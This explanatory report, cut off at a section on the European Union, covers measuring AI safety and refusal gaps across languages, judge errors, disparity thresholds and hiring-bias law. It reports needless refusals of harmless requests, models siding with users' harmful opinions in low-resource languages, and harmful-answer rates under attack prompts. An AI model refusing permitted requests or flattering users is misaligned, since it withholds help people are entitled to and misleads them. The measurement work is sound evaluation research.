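The newest models do worse in languages with less text. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built prompts around local situations in several African countries, with harmless and harmful requests for each. Native speakers checked the translations into ten languages, including Amharic, Swahili and isiZulu. An AI judge scored the answers out of 100.

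| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

For the two strongest models, the gap in language quality is much larger than the gap in safety. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same family as the top model, which may have helped that model's scores. The safety score also combines results on harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether a model was too strict or too lenient.

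*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested whether ten leading models are less safe in languages they know less well. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and between 43.6% and 48.3% in Spanish, German, French and Japanese, none of which lacks training data. Across 100 combinations of model and language, attacks succeeded less often where the model scored higher on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.47). But the correlation almost vanished (−0.03) after the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average. So a model that is unusually good at Japanese is not unusually safe in it. The benchmark also adapts its content to each country, so it can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of a country.

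### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A harmful-answer rate for one language has several possible causes. The model may have weak safeguards in every language, the prompts may be difficult in every language, or something may go wrong only with certain prompts in certain languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with *item response theory*. Exam designers use this method to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here each model takes the place of a student, each harmful prompt is a question, and a refusal is a correct answer. The probability of a safe answer is

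P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The table explains the four main parameters.

| Parameter | Has a separate value for each | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ | model | How safe the model is in general |
| β | prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | language | How much harder prompts in general become in that language |
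| τ | prompt and language together | Any further difficulty of this prompt in this language |

Of the other two parameters, δ raises or lowers a model's safety in a particular language, and α is higher for prompts that sharply separate safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

Suppose a model has a θ of 2, a prompt has a β of 0, and the adjustments have no effect (α is 1 and δ is 0). The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with a γ of 0.5, it falls to 82%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1 in that language, it falls to 62%. A low γ and a high τ would be a reason to check the prompt before retraining the model.

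The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from all its τ values would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale by choosing 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and keeping their τ values close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a form of shrinkage that pulls most τ values towards zero but leaves a few large ones nearly intact. This suits data in which most prompts translate well and a few translate badly. Including τ also raised how often the fitted model ranked an unseen safe answer above an unseen unsafe one, from 88.8% to 94.0%.

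#### When English is the weak point

The study used 315 prompts, each in ten languages, and collected ten answers to every version from each of 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million in total. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how random its output is. Most of the models are smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The Grok models gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

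Zhang and colleagues ran models at up to four settings, so the 22 configurations are not 22 separate findings, and the Grok and DeepSeek results may come from only five models. The evidence is stronger for Grok than for DeepSeek. Even if repeated answers added no information, the Grok gap of 9.7 points would be more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time, or on nine or ten prompts per language, so one or two prompts could change which language came out worst.

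Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second set of prompts, XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations were again most vulnerable in English. These 22 included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than on the first set, so the reversal depends partly on the prompts. The researchers don't know what causes it. English may therefore be a chatbot's worst-served language, and a team that compares every other language with English could mistake a poor result for an acceptable one.

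The study counts any refusal as safe, but not every prompt was harmful. An AI model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using your credit card. A model that needlessly refused this question would get a higher safety score. If it did so more often in one language, users of that language would look better protected.

### What safety training costs

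Safety training can make a model's answers to harmless questions less useful even when the model doesn't refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for this effect by comparing four open models with versions that lacked the safety training. An AI judge read both answers to each harmless but sensitive-sounding prompt and chose the more helpful one. The safety cost in a language L is

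cost(L) = probability that the judge prefers the version without safety training

A cost of 50% means that the judge has no overall preference. Subtracting the cost in English from the cost in another language gives the extra cost for users of that language. Comparing two versions of the same model should largely cancel out its weakness in a language, because a model that writes poor Thai will do so in both versions.

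Yoon and colleagues drew 100 prompts from each of three over-refusal benchmarks and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The table shows averages across the three benchmarks. Its last column includes only pairs of answers of similar length, since judges often prefer longer answers.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the five other languages | Extra cost | Extra cost, similar lengths |
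| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 points | +8.0 points |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points | −5.9 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently has a higher "cost" for people who don't write in English, but the table supports this for only two of the four models. For Qwen3, the reported cost was highest for English users. The word "cost" is also misleading for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, because the judge preferred their safety-trained versions in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English.

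With 300 prompts per language, the margin of error for a single language's gap with English is roughly 7 to 8 points. That is precise enough to establish Gemma-3's gaps, which range from 16 to 21 points, and most of Qwen2.5's, but not Qwen2.5's 5.6-point gap for Chinese or any of Llama's. A single benchmark has only 100 prompts per language and a margin of up to 14 points, so most differences on one benchmark could be noise. Using the same questions in each language may narrow these margins somewhat.

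On 300 prompts unrelated to safety, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. This suggests that most of the gap comes from the models' caution rather than a general difference between the versions.

Needless refusals explain only part of the gap between languages. On one benchmark, Gemma-3 refused 1% of harmless prompts in English (1 of 100) and 6.8% in the other languages (34 of 500). On another, it refused 15% in English and 15.6% in other languages. When both versions answered, the judge usually preferred one because its information was more usable or more complete. Counting only refusals would have missed this difference.

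#### The double penalty

Yoon and colleagues also measured how much safety training reduced harmful answers. They describe a "double penalty" for languages where the training gives less protection than in English but causes more needless refusals. They say that most of the languages face this penalty, but in their figures it applies to about half of the 20 combinations of model and language.

The differences in protection are often small. For Gemma-3, training reduced harmful answers by 78.4 percentage points in English and by 76.2 to 77.5 points in the four languages with a double penalty. With 315 harmful prompts per language, differences of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance. Llama-3.3 has a clear gap in harmful answers (7.9% in English and 16.2% in Vietnamese) but no clear gap in needless refusals. None of the four models clearly shows both parts of the double penalty.

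#### Checking the method with matched models

The versions without safety training might also differ from the originals in other ways. To check, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on 80,000 examples each. Both copies were trained on the same 60,000 examples. The remaining 20,000 were English safety examples for one copy and ordinary instructions in several languages for the other.

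The cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The larger Qwen3 model, where cost was measured differently, also had its highest cost in English. The gap between English and Chinese was 16.4 points in the matched copies but only 1.8 points in the larger model. The researchers left out Korean because the small copies often wrote broken Korean.

This replication supports the method but not the main result, because English users fared worst in it. Nobody has repeated the check with Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, the two models where users of other languages fared worse. A developer could run the check on its own model by keeping a copy from before safety training, but an outside auditor of a closed model usually can't get such a copy.

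### Answers that leave something out

A model can also give less complete answers in one language to questions that have little to do with safety training. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit, tested this in June 2026, before the US midterm elections (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). It asked six current models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, plus five questions per state that contained a false or misleading claim. People graded the answers to the practical questions, with help from an AI model, against a key based on official sources.

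| Result | English | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Practical questions: outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| False claims: model rejected the claim | 91% | 89% |
| False claims: model pointed to an official source | 81% | 69% |

The gap in complete answers between English and Spanish is 16 points, although one passage of the report gives it as 14. Nearly two-thirds of the gap came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. They rejected false claims about equally often in both languages, so an auditor who tested only for misinformation would have found almost no language gap.

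The overall gap is too large for chance to explain easily. Each language had 900 answers to practical questions, from six models answering the same 150 questions. Even if the models always succeeded or failed together, the gap would still be almost three standard errors. A single model's result is weaker evidence. GPT-5.5, which did best, gave about 134 complete answers out of 150 in English and 123 in Spanish, a difference that could be due to chance.

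The institute sent each question only once and accessed five of the six models through their developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have. It also chose states with recent legal changes, where models are more likely to be out of date. The human graders rechecked the pairs of English and Spanish answers that differed most. This was sensible, but it is more likely to catch mistakes that exaggerate the gap than mistakes that hide it.

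Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic analyzed 309,815 conversations from May 2026 in the 20 most used languages on its site. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Anthropic found that Claude was warmest in Hindi, most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Claude questioned assumptions and asked for evidence more often in English and Russian.

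These differences may only be a matter of politeness, or they may make Claude's help worse in some languages. A woman who asks in Hindi whether her business plan is sound might appreciate a warm reply, but she would be worse off if it left out a flaw that Claude would have pointed out in Russian. The study doesn't measure which of these happens. The labels were also assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study. Anthropic checked its labeling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out that the labels depend on the language.

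### Bad translations and unfamiliar ideas

All of these comparisons depend on the prompts meaning the same thing in each language. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 human-translated benchmark prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters found noticeable problems in 11% of them. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A model that explained how to warm up a car would be giving a harmless answer, but a test that expected a refusal could count it as a failure.

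Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across all prompts, but it mattered much more for the extremes. The 50 prompts with the largest τ values included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Reading the most extreme prompts in each language is therefore a quick way to find mistranslations. For the chatbot team, one bad translation among 40 prompts could add 2.5 percentage points to a group's refusal rate.

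Even an accurate translation can change what a prompt means to its readers. Native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned US institutions or slurs that mean little elsewhere, and others sounded less threatening or more formal than in English. Thirty prompts are too few to estimate how common such mismatches are.

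Lemofouet and colleagues also point out that translated tests miss harms that don't exist in English. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tried to avoid this by writing 500 prompts about topics such as caste, religion and politics in South Asia, a quarter of them harmless. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Ten models gave 60,000 answers in total, which GPT-4o labeled as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

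The main finding was that a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Requiring all 12 labels to match is a very strict test. Even if each language independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time.

The judge's mistakes make the figure even harder to interpret. Its agreement with human labelers had a kappa of about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given how common each label was, they agreed on roughly 76% of answers. If the judge were wrong on the other 24%, independently in each language, it would label all 12 answers correctly only 4% of the time, even for a model that treated every language identically. Real errors are probably not independent, so the true effect is unknown. Sending each prompt 12 times in the same language would have shown how much disagreement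 to expect without any language gap.

### Incoherent answers

A model that writes a language badly may produce text that helps nobody. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and found it often in African languages. It can distort both main outcomes. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in one language, with these results:

| | Refused | Incoherent | Answered |
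| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 5 | 20 | 75 |

If the judge counts incoherent answers as refusals, the model seems to refuse 80% of harmful requests and 25% of harmless ones, which makes it look both safer and stricter than it is. If the judge counts them as answers, the measured harmful-answer rate rises from 20% to 40%. Reporting incoherent answers separately avoids both errors. It also helps developers choose the right fix, because making the model less cautious would not make its answers more coherent.

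Misunderstood prompts sometimes have little effect on measured safety. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the Grok models looked safer in low-resource languages only because they hadn't understood the prompts. Just 2.2% of the answers showed signs of this, and correcting for it changed the harmful-answer rates by less than 1 point. *HealMed* counts a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. This keeps most incoherent text out of the refusal rate, but it also leaves out partial refusals.

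Another solution is to use prepared replies, so that the model doesn't have to write any. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how readily six small open models agree with users' opinions, including harmful ones. They gave each model two replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, and calculated the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the model assigned to each. The reply with the higher average counted as the model's choice.

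The models chose agreement 11 to 36 percentage points more often in five languages that are almost absent from their training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in widely used languages. People had checked the replies, so bad grammar can't explain the gap. But a model may prefer a reply because its wording is more natural, and it might not write the reply it prefers. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, so it suits developers better than outside auditors.

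### Judges that are worse in some languages

Most of these studies rely on an AI judge, which can be less accurate in some languages than in others. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the judge's agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.96 in English and 0.80 to 0.83 across all ten languages. The human graders used machine translation for some languages, so part of the difference may be due to the graders' own errors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a ten-language exercise that used disagreement between the judge and human annotators as one of its main measures. When Azime and colleagues tried out different models as judges, some blocked the harmful material they were supposed to grade.

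Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. If the team is measuring refusals, *sensitivity* is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals. *Specificity* is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the rate that a judge will report:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

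Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests in both English and Hindi, but the judge is better at English.

| | English | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True refusal rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 98% | 92% |
| Real refusals the judge finds | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Other answers it mistakes for refusals | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Reported refusal rate | 6.4% | 11.1% |

The judge has created a gap of 4.7 points between two groups that the model treats identically. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, because the reported rate for Hindi would converge on 11.1% rather than 5%. With 40 prompts per language, the team would expect about three reported refusals in English and four in Hindi, and would probably dismiss the difference. With 4,000 prompts per language, the false gap would be more than seven standard errors.

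Specificity matters most when refusals are rare. If the true rate in both languages were 0.34%, the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1, the same judge would label 2.3% of English responses and 8.2% of Hindi responses as refusals, and nearly all of those labels would be wrong.

#### Correcting the reported rate

If the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the formula for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

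true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Hindi, this gives (0.111 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.031 / 0.62, or 5%. For English it gives 0.044 / 0.88, also 5%.

The team has to estimate the judge's accuracy from a sample of answers labeled by people, and any error in these estimates carries over into the corrected rate. A small denominator, J, magnifies the error because the variance of the corrected rate is proportional to 1/J². Estimating specificity from 100 labeled Hindi answers that aren't refusals, by itself, would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 4.2 points, almost as large as the rate itself. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,700 such answers in Hindi but only about 230 in English, where the judge is more accurate.

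The correction can even produce impossible rates. If the judge reported 2 refusals in 40 Hindi answers, the formula would give a rate of −5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one, and that comparing corrected rates can show the wrong one as higher.

Correcting refusal rates in one language with the judge's accuracy figures from another is especially risky. Suppose the true refusal rate is 5% in English and 8% in Hindi, but the judge detects only 60% of Hindi refusals and has a specificity of 99% in Hindi. The measured Hindi rate would be 5.7%. Correcting it with the English accuracy figures would give 4.2%, so the model would seem to refuse Hindi speakers less often than English speakers when it refuses them more often.

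For a team with few human labelers, rereading every answer that the judge marks as a refusal is often a better use of their time. In the example with a true rate of 5% in both languages, they would reread 64 of every 1,000 answers in English and 111 in Hindi. Removing the wrongly marked answers would leave rates of 4.5% in English and 3.5% in Hindi, so the false gap would shrink from 4.7 points to 1 point and reverse direction. The remaining gap comes from refusals that the judge missed, which the labelers can estimate by reading a random sample of the other answers. If there are only 40 answers per group, a Hindi speaker can read them all.

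## What a disparity threshold has to specify

Suppose the chatbot team has checked its prompts and labels and confirmed that the model refused 5 of the 40 harmless requests from older women writing in Hindi. The team's release rule determines whether it can release the model. A *disparity threshold* sets a maximum difference or ratio between groups. A *floor* sets a minimum standard for every group regardless of how other groups fare, such as a refusal rate of at most 10%. Writing such a rule requires at least seven choices, and each can change whether the model passes. The table applies pairs of plausible rules to the same data: 5 refusals in 40 requests for this group and 48 in 960 overall.

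| Choice | A rule the group passes | A rule the group fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Answer rate at least 0.8 times the overall rate (0.92) | Refusal rate at most 1.25 times the overall rate (2.5) |
| Groups | At most 10% refusals for older users as a whole (5.7%) | At most 10% for older women writing in Hindi (12.5%) |
| Reference group | At most 10 points above the overall rate (7.5) | At most 10 points above the best group (12.5) |
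| Difference or ratio | At most 10 points above the overall rate (7.5) | At most twice the overall rate (2.5) |
| Tolerance | At most 10 points above the overall rate (7.5) | At most 5 points above it (7.5) |
| Smallest cell | At most 10% refusals in cells of 50 or more (exempt) | At most 10% in cells of 30 or more (12.5%) |
| Burden of proof | Pass unless the data show a rate above 10% | Pass only if the data show a rate below 10% |

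A team should write down its rule before the test, because once it has seen the results, it can choose a rule that gives the verdict it wants.

The rule also has to specify which version of the product it covers. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the developer interface with no added instructions, and to 99.53% on the consumer site, where it follows Anthropic's standing instructions. With a floor of 95%, the consumer version would pass easily. The result for the developer version would depend on whether the rule requires evidence that a version meets the floor or fails it only on evidence that it falls short, because the margin of error (0.73 points either way) includes 95%.

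### The four-fifths rule

The best-known disparity threshold comes from US employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which compare how often an employer selects applicants of each race, sex and ethnic group. The test is

group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate ≥ 4/5

Agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group, whatever the employer intended.

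To apply this rule to a chatbot, the team has to decide what counts as being selected. If it means getting an answer, the chatbot passes for the older women, whose answer rate is 0.92 times the overall rate and 0.875 times the rate for groups with no refusals. If the team compares refusal rates instead, the older women's rate is 2.5 times the overall rate, and the chatbot fails any version of the rule.

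The first version would hardly ever catch a refusal gap. When the reference refusal rate is r, a group passes as long as its own refusal rate is no higher than

1 − 0.8 × (1 − r)

If r is 5%, the model could refuse a group 24% of the time and still pass. If r is 0.34%, the rate for Fable 5.1 on its consumer site, it could refuse a group 20% of the time, about 60 times the average. The rule has more effect in hiring, where employers often turn away most applicants. If the best-treated group has a selection rate of 10%, a rate below 8% for any other group fails the rule.

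Inverting the ratio creates the opposite problem. If no group's refusal rate may exceed 1.25 times the overall 5%, the limit is 6.25%, and a group fails with three refusals in 40. Eight of the 24 groups in the running example have three or more. Even if every group's true rate were 5%, each would have a 32% chance of failing, and the chance that all 24 passed would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The agencies knew that small numbers make the ratio unreliable. Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not indicate adverse impact if it is based on few people and isn't statistically significant. A ratio above four-fifths may still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice. In an example from the agencies' published questions and answers, an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The women's rate is 10% and the men's is 15%,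 a ratio of 0.67, which is below four-fifths. If the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the women's rate would have been twice the men's. The agencies conclude that four hires are too few for a finding of adverse impact.

### Which groups, compared with whom

The same questions and answers tell employers to compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but do not require them to compare combinations such as Black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that a procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues' imagined program, which approves only Black men and white women, is a counterexample because it would have a perfect ratio of 1 for both race and sex.

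Unlike a floor, a disparity threshold also needs a reference group. Using the overall rate as the reference hides part of the gap when a group is large, because the overall rate includes that group. Suppose half the users are women, and the model refuses women 15% of the time and men 5%. The overall rate is 10%, so women are 5 points above it but 10 points above men. Comparing each group with everyone outside it avoids this problem. The best-treated group is a poor reference when groups are small, because its rate is probably low partly by luck. A fixed group, such as people writing in English, is more stable, but some models give more harmful answers in English than in other languages.

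A minimum cell size keeps a handful of cases from deciding a release, but it can also exempt every group from the rule. Each of the 24 groups in the running example has 40 prompts, so with a minimum of 50, the model would pass without any group having met the standard. The rule therefore has to specify what happens to groups below the minimum. Merging small groups into larger ones can hide the harm the test is meant to detect. When the team can write more prompts, the simplest solution is to require it to do so.

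The minimum number of prompts per group can come from the test. If the team has to show that a group's refusal rate is below 10%, with at most a 5% risk of error, even a group with no refusals needs at least 29 prompts to pass, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

### The optimist's test and the pessimist's test

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that differ only in the burden of proof. The optimist treats the model as acceptable until the data show otherwise, while the pessimist treats it as unacceptable until the data show that every group is well served. The paper suggests that the pessimist's test may suit uses with greater ethical risks.

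Both tests compare each group with the same minimum, c, on a measure where higher is better. For the chatbot team, this can be the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so a 10% cap on refusals makes c 90%. If m is a group's observed answer rate and n its number of cases, the model fails the optimist's test if, for any group,

m + 1.64 × √( m(1 − m)/n ) < c

It passes the pessimist's test only if, for every group,

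m − 1.64 × √( m(1 − m)/n ) > c

The multiplier 1.64 gives each comparison a 5% risk of error when the sample is large. For the older women, m is 87.5%, n is 40 and the margin is 8.6 points, so the limits are 78.9% and 96.1%. They pass the optimist's test because the upper limit is above 90%, but fail the pessimist's test because the lower limit is below 90%.

The next table shows how often a single group would pass under the same 10% cap. It uses exact probabilities instead of the formula.

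| True refusal rate | Prompts | Passes the optimist's test | Passes the pessimist's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40 | Over 99% | 13% |
| 5% | 400 | Over 99% | 98% |
| 15% | 40 | 76% | Under 1% |
| 15% | 400 | 9% | Under 1% |

With 40 prompts, each test usually returns its default verdict. The test that defaults to release passes most models that break the cap, and the test that defaults to blocking rejects most models that meet it comfortably. With 400 prompts, the two tests usually agree, except on groups whose true rate is close to 10%.

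#### Turning the tests into scores

An auditor can compute the highest c that a model could meet instead of fixing c in advance. The optimist's score is the lowest of the groups' upper limits, and the model is "fair up to" that value. The pessimist's score is the lowest of the lower limits. (The paper's text describes it as the highest lower limit, but its formula gives the lowest.) In the running example, both scores (96.1% and 78.9%) come from the older women, because all cells are the same size and theirs has the most refusals.

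When cells differ in size, the two scores often come from different groups. Himmelreich and colleagues calculated both scores for the accuracy of models trained on 18 public datasets. In their tables, different groups set the two scores for 11 of the 18. In a dataset of Americans' incomes, 4,256 white men in their fifties set the optimist's score of 81.2%, while ten men in their sixties whose race was recorded as "other" set the pessimist's score of 69.0%. The optimist's test tends to flag large groups with mediocre results, because only a large group provides enough data to prove a failure, while the pessimist's test tends to flag tiny groups about which little is known.

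In one dataset, the pessimist's score came from a group with a single member and was −10.6%. Accuracy can't be negative, so the formula is faulty. Like the textbook interval, it also fails when there are no refusals, so a group with no refusals on five prompts passes any minimum below 100%. A team using the pessimist's test should calculate exact limits.

#### Who gains from more testing

The burden of proof determines whether a developer benefits from collecting more data. Under the optimist's test, a developer whose model refuses a group 15% of the time passes 76% of the time with 40 prompts but only 9% with 400, which gives it an incentive to test less. Himmelreich and colleagues recognize this incentive. Under the pessimist's test, a developer whose model refuses the group 5% of the time raises its chance of passing from 13% to 98% by testing more.

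They also looked for the incentive in their 18 datasets. As in their check of weighted gaps, they added members of the group that determined each score, a tenth at a time, and retrained the models at each step. The optimist's score tended to rise, so they conclude that this score doesn't discourage data collection in practice, at least on these datasets.

That conclusion doesn't apply to the chatbot team. In the experiment, the added people were training data, so the models could improve as the group grew. Extra test prompts don't change a finished chatbot; they only narrow the margins of error in its results. Under the optimist's test, narrower margins can't help a developer whose model exceeds the cap.

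### Getting every group past the rule

A release rule usually applies to all the groups together, so the team has to plan for the chance that every one of them passes. Suppose the true refusal rate is 5% in all 24 groups and the cap is 10%. To have an 80% chance of passing the pessimist's test, one group needs about 184 prompts. But if each of the 24 groups has an 80% chance, and each has its own prompts, the chance that all of them pass is

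0.8²⁴ = 0.5%

For an 80% chance that all 24 pass, each needs a 99.1% chance, which takes about 410 prompts per group.

| Prompts per group | Prompts in total | Chance that one group passes | Chance that all 24 pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 960 | 13% | Practically zero |
| 184 | 4,416 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 410 | 9,840 | 99% | 80% |

The last two rows use the normal approximation. An exact test needs slightly more prompts, about 425 per group. If all the groups answered the same questions, their results would tend to rise and fall together, so the chance that all of them pass would be somewhat higher than the table shows.

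If the true rate is 7% for the older women and 5% for everyone else, the model meets the cap but would pass a test with 410 prompts per group only about half the time. A reliable test therefore needs more prompts when the cap is close to the rates a developer expects.

Checking that every group's refusal rate is below a cap can take many prompts, even when the model rarely refuses anyone. If the true rate is 0.34% in every group and the cap is 1%, an 80% chance that all 24 groups pass requires more than 2,000 prompts per group, or over 50,000 in total.

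#### When to correct for the number of groups

Himmelreich and colleagues point to the Bonferroni correction for handling many groups at once. The optimist's test needs a correction of this kind. If every group's true rate were exactly 10%, each would have a 4.2% chance of failing an exact test with 40 prompts, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one failed.

The pessimist's test doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons if the only decision is whether to release the model. The model is released only if every group passes, so a wrongful release requires a pass from a group whose true rate is at or above the cap. Such a group has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of a wrongful release is also at most 5%, however many groups are tested. A Bonferroni correction would raise the requirement from about 410 prompts per group to about 750. The correction is necessary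 when an auditor issues a separate certificate for each group, as in Cherian and Candès's method, because even one false certificate then counts as an error.

Retesting raises a group's chance of passing. If the team can try again with new prompts after each failure and count only the latest result, a group at exactly 10% has a 5% chance of passing with one attempt, almost 10% with two, and 23% with five. A rule should either limit the number of attempts or require the team to combine the results in a test designed for repeated looks at the data.

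A complete rule for the team might then read: "We will release the consumer version only if an exact one-sided test at the 5% level shows a refusal rate below 10% for each of the 24 groups. We will use at least 425 independently written harmless prompts per group, and Hindi speakers will check the Hindi labels. We will not repeat the test unless the model has changed."

### What existing laws require

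Most legal rules on group performance leave out several of these choices. Of the four rules in the table, only the US guidelines set a number, and none limits how much more often a general-purpose chatbot may refuse one group than another.

| Rule | Maximum gap | Groups | Small groups | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Uniform Guidelines, 1978 | Four-fifths of the highest selection rate, as a guide | Race, sex and ethnicity, each on its own | Yearly checks only for groups that are at least 2% of the workforce or local labor force | Federal agencies have retreated from enforcement since 2025 |
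| New York City Local Law 144 | None | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Auditor may leave out categories below 2% of the data | City began enforcement in July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | People or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used | No stated minimum | In May 2026, negotiators agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
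| Colorado's 2024 AI law | None | Legally protected classes | No stated minimum | Legislators replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027 |

#### The United States

The four-fifths ratio has always been an enforcement guide, not a full legal test. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, once a worker shows that a hiring practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The law therefore divides the burden of proof between the two sides, while the optimist's and pessimist's tests each assign it to one.

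In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to eliminate such liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its civil rights rules for organizations it funds. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII also allows workers to sue employers themselves.

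New York City's law covers software that substantially assists employers in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. Unlike the federal guidelines, the city's rules also require these ratios for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. But the rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still use the tool under this law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city was enforcing the law ineffectively.

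The auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but has to justify the omission and still report the category's size and selection rate. But this limit depends on a category's share of the data, not its number of cases. In a dataset of a million applicants, 2% is 20,000 people, more than enough for a precise estimate. A limit based on shares would also work badly for a chatbot tested on many groups. With 54 groups of equal size (six language varieties, three age bands and three gender categories), each would be 1.9% of the data, so an auditor could leave out all of them.

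Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of AI in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required organizations using such systems to assess their impact every year. The law didn't specify what ratio or difference would count as discrimination. It never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and a federal executive order singled it out for criticism in December 2025. Legislators later replaced it with a law that focuses on telling people when a system has influenced a decision about them and giving them ways to challenge it.

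#### The European Union

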